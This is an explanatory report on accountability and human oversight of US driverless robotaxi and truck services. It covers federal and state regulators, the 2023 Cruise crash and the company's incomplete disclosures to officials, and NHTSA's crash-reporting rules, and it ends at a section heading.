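# Accountability and human oversight of driverless vehicle services

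## Driverless services and the present system of oversight

A driverless service is a commercial passenger or freight service whose vehicles run with no human driver on board. Most in the United States are robotaxis, which passengers hail through a phone app, and a smaller number are long-distance trucks. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, and by November 2026 it served 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The companies say their vehicles are safer than human drivers. Many city officials, emergency workers and unions, including the Teamsters, object that nobody at the scene is accountable for what the vehicle does, and the unions want a trained person back on board. Both positions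 depend on how well public authorities can check these companies now.

### What the vehicle does by itself

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels defined by the standards body SAE International. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking, Level 1 handles either steering or speed, and Level 2 handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam, but a person must take over when those conditions end. Level 4 does not need a person to take over, provided the vehicle stays within the limits its makers set. Level 5 would work anywhere, but nobody has deployed it, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The driverless services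 now on the road are Level 4.

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle at Levels 3 to 5. It detects the surroundings with cameras and other sensors, predicts what other road users will do, and steers, brakes and accelerates. A remote employee may send it advice, but the ADS still does the driving. Engineers call the conditions in which it is permitted to drive its operational design domain. These include a mapped area, certain types of road, certain weather and sometimes certain hours. Companies widen the domain as they gain confidence. Waymo, for example, did not carry paying passengers on freeways until 2025.

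When an ADS meets something outside its domain or develops a fault, it has no driver to hand over to, so it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stopped state such as parked at the roadside. The remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops. A car that halts in a traffic lane may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a state bill on robotaxi staffing.

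### Who runs them, and how many

Waymo is by far the largest fleet company. It had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The recall papers it filed on November 19 covered 4,488, apparently its whole driverless fleet, as AutoSpies reported in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo says little about where its vehicles are. Bloomberg estimated that in September there were more than 1,200 in and around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, figures relayed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). By November, Los Angeles alone had more than 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

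The size of Tesla's driverless fleet in Texas depends on which cars one counts. On November 25, Tesla Mag, in *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, found 1,556 Teslas on the state's public register of automated vehicles: 734 Model Y cars with ordinary controls and 822 Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The next day Tesla added 285 Cybercabs, bringing their total to 1,107, but riders had logged only 518 of them on the road, as Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. A registered car does not necessarily carry passengers, as Teslarati noted in *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register in mid-November, whereas Bloomberg's September estimates for its four Texas cities add up to roughly 500. Two months of growth may explain some of the gap, and cars waiting to enter service probably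 explain much of the rest. Some of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis still carried a human safety monitor in October, so not all of them count as driverless.

Zoox, an Amazon company, builds its own robotaxi without a steering wheel and launched its service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Uber mostly sells rides in other companies' cars, including Waymo's in Atlanta and Austin, and aims to have 700 robotaxis on its network worldwide by the end of 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027* (2026). A passenger may therefore book with one company and ride in a vehicle that another runs. Aurora, the best-known developer of driverless trucks, plans to put 200 more on the road by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Companies in this business have missed such targets before.

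### What the federal government checks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and much else. Under the American rule of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can challenge the declaration afterwards. Most other countries require approval before sale.

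The standards also concern equipment far more than driving. No federal standard yet sets a level of driving skill an ADS must reach. NHTSA opened a rulemaking on that subject in 2020 and was still analyzing the comments in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, notified NHTSA, and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency said it would examine how far the certification depended on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls. The brake standard is a particular difficulty because it calls for a foot control, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz explained in *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). NHTSA followed up with 21 questions and threatened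 fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer properly. Tesla kept expanding the service in the meantime, opening Cybercab rides in Dallas on November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Zoox took the other legal route and asked NHTSA for an exemption. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted its vehicles from parts of eight standards for commercial service, with a ceiling of 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox also had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully met the standards. The company that didn't ask for an exemption has no such ceiling, at least until the audit ends.

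Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA's main power is to act on safety defects. A complaint, a police report or one of the crash reports that companies must file can prompt the agency to request information and then to open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, though manufacturers often file one without an order. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, also investigates crashes, but it can only recommend changes.

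For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update, and a company that owns every affected car can carry it out internally. Waymo did so in June 2026 and gave the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions, and on May 18 seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company committee restricted freeway driving. The company's Safety Board decided on June 8 to conduct a recall, new software began to reach the 3,871 vehicles on June 16, and freeway trips resumed on June 25. Waymo had no outside owners to notify. NHTSA (2026) wrote to acknowledge the recall and asked Waymo to check the details the agency was about to publish. Waymo's chronology includes no agency test of the new software before the cars returned to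 the freeway.

Despite the repair, Waymo's cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury. The company filed another recall on November 19 and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that it had updated its software to fix a fault that let its cars set off again while a stopped school bus still had its red lights flashing. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy worked, because most of the incidents came after the fix, as Engadget reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The federal system does detect failed repairs, but it does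 so while the cars are driving on public roads.

### What states and cities check

States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, and set insurance rules. Federal law bars them from setting a vehicle standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. Within that limit, their rules vary widely. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles.

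California has the most elaborate system, in which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issue separate permits. Suppose a company wants to run a paid robotaxi service in San Jose with a new car. At the design stage, it decides whether to keep the steering wheel and pedals. If it keeps them and the car meets federal safety standards, the company certifies the car itself and no public body approves the design. If it removes them, it can apply for an exemption, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can refuse, or certify the car anyway, as Tesla did.

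Next the company needs permission to operate the car on California's roads. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver at the wheel and another for testing without one, and it can refuse either. In June 2026, 36 companies held the permit to test with a driver, but only six had received the driverless one. To move beyond testing, the company needs a DMV deployment permit. State law requires the DMV to approve the application if it finds that the company has met the requirements and done enough testing to show that the vehicles are safe, so the agency could not refuse because of a general dislike of robotaxis.

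To charge fares, the company must then get permission from the CPUC, which regulates businesses that carry passengers for pay and is the last agency that can refuse before the first paid ride. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), the CPUC has a pilot program for non-commercial test service and a further permit for commercial robotaxis, and it accepts only companies that already hold the DMV's permits.

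San Jose officials cannot regulate robotaxis, which frustrates Dave Cortese, a state senator from the area, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. San Diego officials have asked the state for more say over where and when the cars run. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority could only write to the CPUC asking it to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. The CPUC approved the plan that August. Airports are a partial exception, because robotaxis need an airport's consent to pick people up there. In November 2026, Waymo was still negotiating for access to Los Angeles International.

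Until 2026, once a driverless service had launched, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit, as it did with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Rules dated April 28, 2026 let it instead restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, hours or road types, or require a person in the vehicle under certain conditions. The same rules opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks, which also need permits.

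The DMV soon used its new powers. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter (2026) recounted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in other states. The DMV said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the ban will last until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action. The trouble dated from the spring, but the ban came six days after the Burlingame incident, which is very quick compared with a federal investigation.

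The imagined robotaxi would face a shorter approval process in Texas. Since May 28, 2026, a fleet company there has needed a single state authorization. The company must declare that its vehicles comply with federal rules and carry a recording device and insurance, and it must ensure that they can reach a minimal risk condition, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. For the Cybercab, though, the declaration of federal compliance rested on Tesla's own certificate, so before the first ride both the state and federal governments were in effect relying on Tesla's assurance.

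### What disappears with the driver

All these agencies deal with companies and vehicles, but much of the everyday control of traffic works through the driver, whom a driverless service removes.

A driver has passed a test. The state has examined that individual's eyesight, knowledge and skill, and it can take the license away. With an ADS, the DMV reviews a company's application and test results. The scale changes too: a suspended license removes one bad driver, whereas a software fault may sit in thousands of cars at once. (So may the repair, which is a real advantage when the repair works.)

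When a driverless vehicle breaks traffic rules in California, local authorities can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Unlike a driver's ticket, the notice carries no fine of its own, though it may lead to DMV action.

After a crash, a police officer can ask a driver for a name and an account of what happened, and can check whether the driver is drunk or exhausted. A robotaxi's record of the crash will often be better than any driver's memory, but the fleet company holds that record.

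Drivers also follow an officer's instructions to stop, take a side street or move the car. On Interstate 280 the officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. In May 2026 another Waymo stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand, lost sight of the officer behind passing cars, then rolled forward and hit a vehicle. During the San Francisco blackout, people trying to get cars moved had to phone the company, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

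Drivers also do small physical jobs. A trucker who breaks down sets out warning devices on the road. A driverless truck cannot do this, so the federal trucking regulator has granted an exemption that lets such trucks flash beacons mounted on the cab instead. A taxi driver can pull over when a passenger is frightened. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die when the Waymo they were riding in drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

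The software might take over some of these functions, and a remote employee, a technician in a van or the fleet company's lawyers might take over others. Who takes over each one, and who checks that they do it?

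## What makes oversight independent

A fleet company could take over all the driver's duties and then check its own work. People disagree about whether that would be enough, partly because they want different things from a check. Oversight, accountability, transparency and liability are related, but a company can provide one without the others. A 2023 crash in San Francisco gives an example of each. On October 2, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

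Oversight means that someone outside the company can examine its conduct and make it change. To settle a case over the crash, Cruise offered to send the CPUC extra safety reports. The offer would have added oversight without transparency because, as the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) objected, it did not address public access to the documents.

Transparency means outsiders can see the facts. In January 2024 Cruise published a long, unflattering report on its dealings with regulators, but this gave readers no power over the company.

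Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to an authority and accept consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Cruise was accountable to NHTSA in this sense and paid a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024, a negotiated settlement that gave the pedestrian no rights.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Cruise paid the injured pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024). A private settlement like this compensates the person, but the company doesn't have to tell the public what went wrong.

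### Five questions to ask of any checker

Companies use the word "independent" loosely. Cruise presented the January 2024 report as third-party findings, although the law firm that wrote it was working for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors (GM). Five questions give a better idea of how independent a checker is from the company.

- Who collects the evidence? A checker who sees only what the company selects will miss whatever the company overlooked or preferred not to show.
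- Who pays the checker? An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy.
- Can the checker compel answers? Without that power, a company can simply decline an awkward question.
- Can it stop the service? If not, the vehicles keep running while everyone argues.
- Can it publish? Other agencies, rival companies and the public learn nothing from a finding that stays in a drawer.

| Checker | Who collects the evidence | Who pays | Can it compel answers? | Can it stop the service? | Can it publish? |
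|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-assessment | The company | The company | No outsider asks | Only if managers agree | The company decides |
| Safety case with an outside assessor | The company, for the assessor to review | Usually the company | As far as the contract allows | No, but it can withhold approval | Usually only with consent |
| Safety management system | Company staff | The company | Only inside the company | Only if managers agree | The company decides |
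| California DMV and CPUC | Mostly the company | The state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NHTSA | Mostly the company | The federal government | Yes, with fines | Only by acting on a defect | Yes |
| NTSB | Its own investigators, with company help | The federal government | Yes | No | Yes, it must |

Self-assessment is the weakest of these forms of oversight. Since 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has invited developers to publish voluntary accounts of how they handle safety, but it does not approve them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and urged NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, but it had no power to require this.

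A safety case is more demanding. It is a written argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use, broken down into smaller claims with evidence for each. A company that claims its car can safely carry passengers downtown at night must also claim, among much else, that the car detects people in the dark, and support that with test results. A good assessor looks for gaps in the argument, for example by asking whether the company has tested with a person lying on the road or under the car.

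The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the standards organization UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no minimum level of driving performance, so two companies could follow it and end up with cars of quite different quality.

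A safety management system, which airlines have used for years, concerns the organization more than the car. Managers write a safety policy and name the people responsible, staff look for hazards and decide how to control them, and someone later checks that the controls work. The NTSB faulted Uber's test division for lacking such a system. Cruise had one, which GM mentioned to investors. Cruise also had a written playbook for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive".

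The NTSB comes closest to full independence. It selects which highway crashes to investigate, in coordination with state investigators (*49 U.S.C. § 1131*). It can order government agencies and transport companies to submit written reports (*49 USC 1113*), and it can issue subpoenas. Congress requires it to publish a report on every accident it investigates (*Title 49*). Other agencies may join an investigation, but under the U.S. Code they have no part in deciding the probable cause, so NHTSA gets no vote on whether a gap in its own rules contributed to a crash.

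Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's work separate from liability by barring the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for incident inspectors with a similar no-blame role. But the Board is not wholly independent of the companies. It normally invites manufacturers to take part in the fact-finding because their engineers understand the machines. The Board can only make recommendations, as it did after investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

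### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m., a woman entered the crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and drove away. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped.

The car had not detected that she was underneath, and it moved again. According to an explanation a Cruise engineer prepared the next morning, the event had counted as a "minor collision", for which the car was designed to pull over. It was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition when it got up to 7 miles per hour with her beneath it, and she was still there when it finally stopped.

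The fullest account of what followed is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise's staff reached the scene within 15 minutes, and a contractor photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. A company lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly" in a meeting to prepare for NHTSA.

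The executives were also preoccupied with correcting early news stories, which had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Cruise gave reporters a statement that its car had stopped immediately after the impact, and showed them a video that ended before the car touched the woman. The company kept using both after its leaders knew about the dragging.

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole incident and then wait for questions. Its meeting with NHTSA was at 10:30 a.m. on October 3. The engineer played the video over a poor home internet connection, and it kept freezing. According to at least two people present, he paused it at the impact and never resumed. Nobody mentioned the dragging, and the NHTSA officials thanked Cruise for getting in touch so quickly.

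Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later, it filed the written crash report that federal rules require within a day. The form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging. It had given the job to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. About a week later, Cruise filed a follow-up report saying there was nothing new. It did not describe the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA until November 3.

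People still disagree about what the DMV saw at its meeting that morning. The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended at the car's first stop. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which had also attended, backed the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video and that the bad connection may well have hidden the ending. A search of the engineer's computer did not resolve the question. One Cruise employee remembered the meeting as the DMV did.

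Some evidence supports Cruise's account. When the company brought a different recording on October 13, a DMV official reportedly asked where the nine-camera view had gone. The full video was the one with nine cameras, so the officials had probably seen at least part of it. But Cruise admits that nobody told them about the dragging. According to secondhand accounts, one participant said afterwards that the company was lucky the DMV hadn't asked.

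A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong stated in a declaration filed with the commission (CPUC, 2023) that the employee described the car as stopping immediately and did not offer any video. Cruise maintains that it did offer video. Only officials from San Francisco's police, fire and transportation departments clearly learned of the dragging from a Cruise briefing that day. The video played properly at their 3:30 p.m. meeting, and they asked about it.

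### Suspension and penalties

The DMV received its own copy of the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, effective immediately. The DMV said it suspended the commercial permit because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but asking would not lift the suspension. A suspension has no set length, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

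Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had phoned the DMV's director that morning to argue against suspending a permit over an accident that a human had started, but the argument failed. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Fortune (2024).

The fines came later and were small. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), dated December 1, accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and misleading the public about its cooperation. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. In January the commission asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to match. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) accepted the revised settlement on June 20.

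Claims Journal (2024) called that the maximum penalty, and it was the maximum under the provision the commission used. The December 1 ruling had also cited a power to fine public utilities up to $100,000 per offense, with each day counted as a separate offense. If that power covered Cruise, 15 days could have cost the company $1.5 million.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for submitting incomplete crash reports. Cruise also agreed to report every 90 days for at least two years on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise reviewed its own earlier crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury.

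The criminal case against Cruise ended in November 2024 with a deferred prosecution agreement. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000. Under the agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge within three years if Cruise breaks the terms.

The three public penalties add up to $2,112,500, about a quarter of the reported settlement with the pedestrian.

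### Which checks failed

The DMV's power to stop the service worked. The agency suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video, without having to go to court. The suspension also automatically halted Cruise's authority from the CPUC.

The worst failure was in access to evidence. Cruise held the car's recordings, the photographs from the street and the accounts of its remote staff. Even the police, who were at the scene, let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, and in exchange they got a 14-second clip that left out the dragging. Everyone else depended on a video call for evidence.

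Regulators could compel answers only if they knew what to ask for. The CPUC requested information and video on October 5 but did not receive the full recording until two weeks later. Cruise also decided that California's crash form, which includes a written narrative, applied only to cars on a testing permit, so it did not file one for a car in commercial service. Under that interpretation, a company had to explain less to the DMV once it began carrying paying passengers.

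Cruise's concealment was only part of the failure. Officials who knew that the car had dragged the woman didn't promptly tell the public or the officials who could act on it. NHTSA had the complete video on the afternoon of October 3, and city officials watched it the same day. On October 6, *Forbes* reported a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV, the agency with the power to stop the cars, asked Cruise for the full recording on October 10. It later wrote that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

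Who pays the checker matters most in investigations after an incident. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but it did not interview the regulators. It also sought out some of the contractors from the scene and two remote workers who had reportedly noticed the car moving, one of whom had told a colleague about seeing and hearing the bumps. By then Cruise had carried out mass layoffs, and they declined or did not reply.

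The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the firm concentrated on the briefings and the criminal charge concerned the written report. Companies also admit things in settlements to avoid a trial. Still, the investigators working for Cruise reached a gentler conclusion than those working for the government, as anyone worried about who pays investigators would have predicted.

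San Francisco asked the CPUC not to rely only on reports that Cruise had commissioned. The public version of the consulting firm Exponent's engineering study of the crash was heavily redacted. SFist reported that the commission declined to conduct its own investigation.

### The argument for outside checking

A fleet company holds nearly all the data about its vehicles and earns money only if they stay on the road. This can distort its judgment even when it is honest. Cruise's executives were right that the Nissan had caused the first collision, but they were so absorbed in proving it that they neglected their own car's part. An outsider with the same video would not have had that preoccupation.

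Koopman has argued for years that the law should require developers to follow the industry's own safety standards, including UL 4600 and its independent assessment. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws engineering lessons from the Cruise material, a subject Quinn Emanuel had excluded from its review. One lesson is that automatically seeking a minimal risk condition after a collision can make things worse.

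Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has proposed testing the machine more directly. In *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019), she drew on how authorities license drivers and pilots. Examiners assume that a human adult can reason about an unfamiliar situation, but a test for software has to check for that ability.

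It is hard to say which approach would have caught the Cruise fault. An examiner would have had to think of putting a dummy under a stopped car, while an assessor reading a safety case would have had to ask why the company believed it was safe to pull over after a collision. The assessor's question seems the more natural of the two, though that may be hindsight.

The companies reply that they have the expertise. Their engineers know the software and change it constantly, and Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes an elaborate internal process for deciding when a system is ready. Outsiders have no agreed alternative, since universities, research institutes and developers had not settled on a preferred way to assess these vehicles by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, for example, required regular reports on the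 company's safety benchmarks but left Cruise to determine which benchmarks it had to meet before expanding and which would require it to cut back.

This is a good reason to involve company engineers, but not to let them make the final decision. The NTSB already accepts their help but determines probable cause itself.

A more troubling objection is that audits turn into paperwork. Cruise had a safety management system, an incident playbook and a procedure for reporting crashes. An auditor checking that these existed, and that reports went in on time, might well have passed the company. San Francisco suggested to the CPUC that any settlement set standards for giving the commission complete video and audio of crashes, so that officials could compare the company's account with the recording. Checking even a sample that way would probably reveal more than reading the procedures, but regulators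 would have to hire people to watch the recordings.

The industry can also point out that recalls and lawsuits already punish unsafe companies. What happened to Cruise seems to support this. It lost its California permits, recalled its fleet, paid the injured pedestrian several times what it paid the government, and replaced much of its senior leadership. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. These consequences would have frightened other companies more than any audit.

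But the heaviest of those losses began with the DMV's suspension order, and the DMV acted on information that Cruise had not volunteered. Lawsuits have a similar weakness. A badly injured person with a good lawyer can force a company to hand over its data, but a near miss leaves no injured person to sue, and many cases settle before the public learns much.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a program in which companies would have outside assessors examine their safety processes and would send the agency the results. Participation would be voluntary, so the agency would learn least about the companies that stayed out.

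## Which incidents companies must report

Unlike AV STEP, NHTSA's Standing General Order is compulsory. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. Cruise broke the order by leaving the dragging out of its written report.

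However, the order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance if nothing was hit.

### How the order works

Federal law lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions, so that it can look for safety defects and check that manufacturers recall faulty vehicles. The agency used this power to send orders directly to named companies. This was quicker than making a regulation, and the terms of the orders are easier to change.

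NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the vehicle manufacturers, makers of driving systems and fleet companies on an attached list. The list had 106 names in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private owners have no duty to report, and neither do new companies until NHTSA adds them. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks the same daily fines that NHTSA threatened in the Cybercab audit, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

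A company's duty to report a crash begins when the company has "notice" of it, which means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't checked it. The deadline runs from that moment, however long ago the crash happened.

The event must also be a crash, which the order defines as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without hitting anything itself. If it brakes for no reason and the van behind swerves into a lamppost, the robotaxi is involved because its driving contributed to the crash.

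A crash is reportable only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this window, a company would not have to report a crash if the ADS switched itself off a second before impact. NHTSA argues that 30 seconds is long enough to cover a handover between the ADS and a human, and any confusion about which of them is driving. A robotaxi's ADS is nearly always engaged, so the rule seldom affects whether a crash must be reported. But if a technician came to move a stranded car, drove it by hand for a minute and then hit a bollard, the crash would seem to fall outside the order.

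The order makes three numbered requests. Under Request No. 1, the company must report a crash within five calendar days if anyone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", if an airbag deploys, or if a tow truck takes a vehicle away. This applies even if the injured person or the deployed airbag is in the other vehicle.

Request No. 2 covers less serious crashes, which the company must report by the 15th of the following month. A crash counts if the company can reasonably expect more than $1,000 of property damage. A crash with less damage still counts if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

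If a company receives materially new information about certain items in a five-day report, including the severity of injuries and the written narrative, Request No. 3 requires it to file an updated report by the 15th of the next month. The company doesn't have to seek out that information. For example, a company that learns from its sensors that an airbag went off doesn't have to find out whether anyone was hurt, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

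### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which had been in force since May 2023, was stricter. A company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and then had to file an update within ten days. It also had to report every other ADS crash, however slight. A company with no crashes had to file a report confirming that. If several companies shared responsibility for a vehicle, each might have to report the same crash.

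The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA gave its reasons in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a document justifying the paperwork. The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA on their own initiative after a particularly noteworthy crash.

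Cruise called the agency early in October 2023 but did not mention the dragging, so an early call is weak evidence that the agency knows what happened. Cruise also filed its written report on time, so the deadline was not the problem in that case, and four extra days probably matter less than what a report leaves out.

With the new threshold for minor crashes, NHTSA wanted instead to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. After reviewing thousands of reports since 2021, it concluded that "fender benders" were less likely than other crashes to give it anything to act on.

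NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year and allows two hours for each, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes apiece for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. The amendment eliminated categories of work that account for 5,639 of the hours saved. Some of the remaining reduction comes from better estimates and more practiced staff, so the 39 percent drop overstates how much time the amendment saved.

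Reporting ADS crashes takes 11,122 of the hours. That averages about 166 hours a year, or roughly a month of one person's time, for each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report them. The hours presumably vary widely by company, since Waymo has thousands of cars on the road and some companies on the list have a handful.

### Six incidents under the rules

The table applies the old and new rules to six hypothetical events. In each, the ADS is driving on a public road and the company learns of the event immediately.

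| Event | Federal report before June 2025 | Federal report now |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a car, and the car's driver goes to the hospital | Within one day | Within five days |
| Another car backs into a stopped robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and no injuries | Monthly | None |
| A robotaxi and a van collide, nobody is hurt, and a tow truck takes the van | Within five days | Within five days |
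| A stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance | None | None |
| A robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus | None | None |
| A robotaxi stalls in a traffic lane and touches nothing | None | None |

Small differences in the facts can change whether a company must report an incident. If the robotaxi had backed into the other car, the company would have to report even $600 of damage. If a robotaxi breaks down and is towed, the company doesn't have to report it, because a tow-away counts only after a crash.

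Whether a company must report an incident can depend on physical contact, as the blocked ambulance shows. If the patient died because of the delay, the company would still have no duty to report under the order. But if the ambulance clipped a parked car while squeezing past, the robotaxi would arguably have contributed to a crash. The company would then have to report the crash if the damage seemed likely to exceed $1,000, and it would enter the federal database.

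The agency considers such incidents dangerous. In July 2026 the Transportation Department said that an automated vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the ...", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA can also learn about such incidents from complaints and news stories, and can then demand answers about them.

The agency defends the narrow scope by saying that the order exists to find defects and that reporting near misses would add to companies' work. It would add work, but the order's purpose is a less convincing reason to exclude near misses, because a defect need not cause a crash. According to Waymo, the eleven closed-lane incidents behind its November recall involved no collision or injury, so none would have required a crash report.

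### Whether the order is still in force

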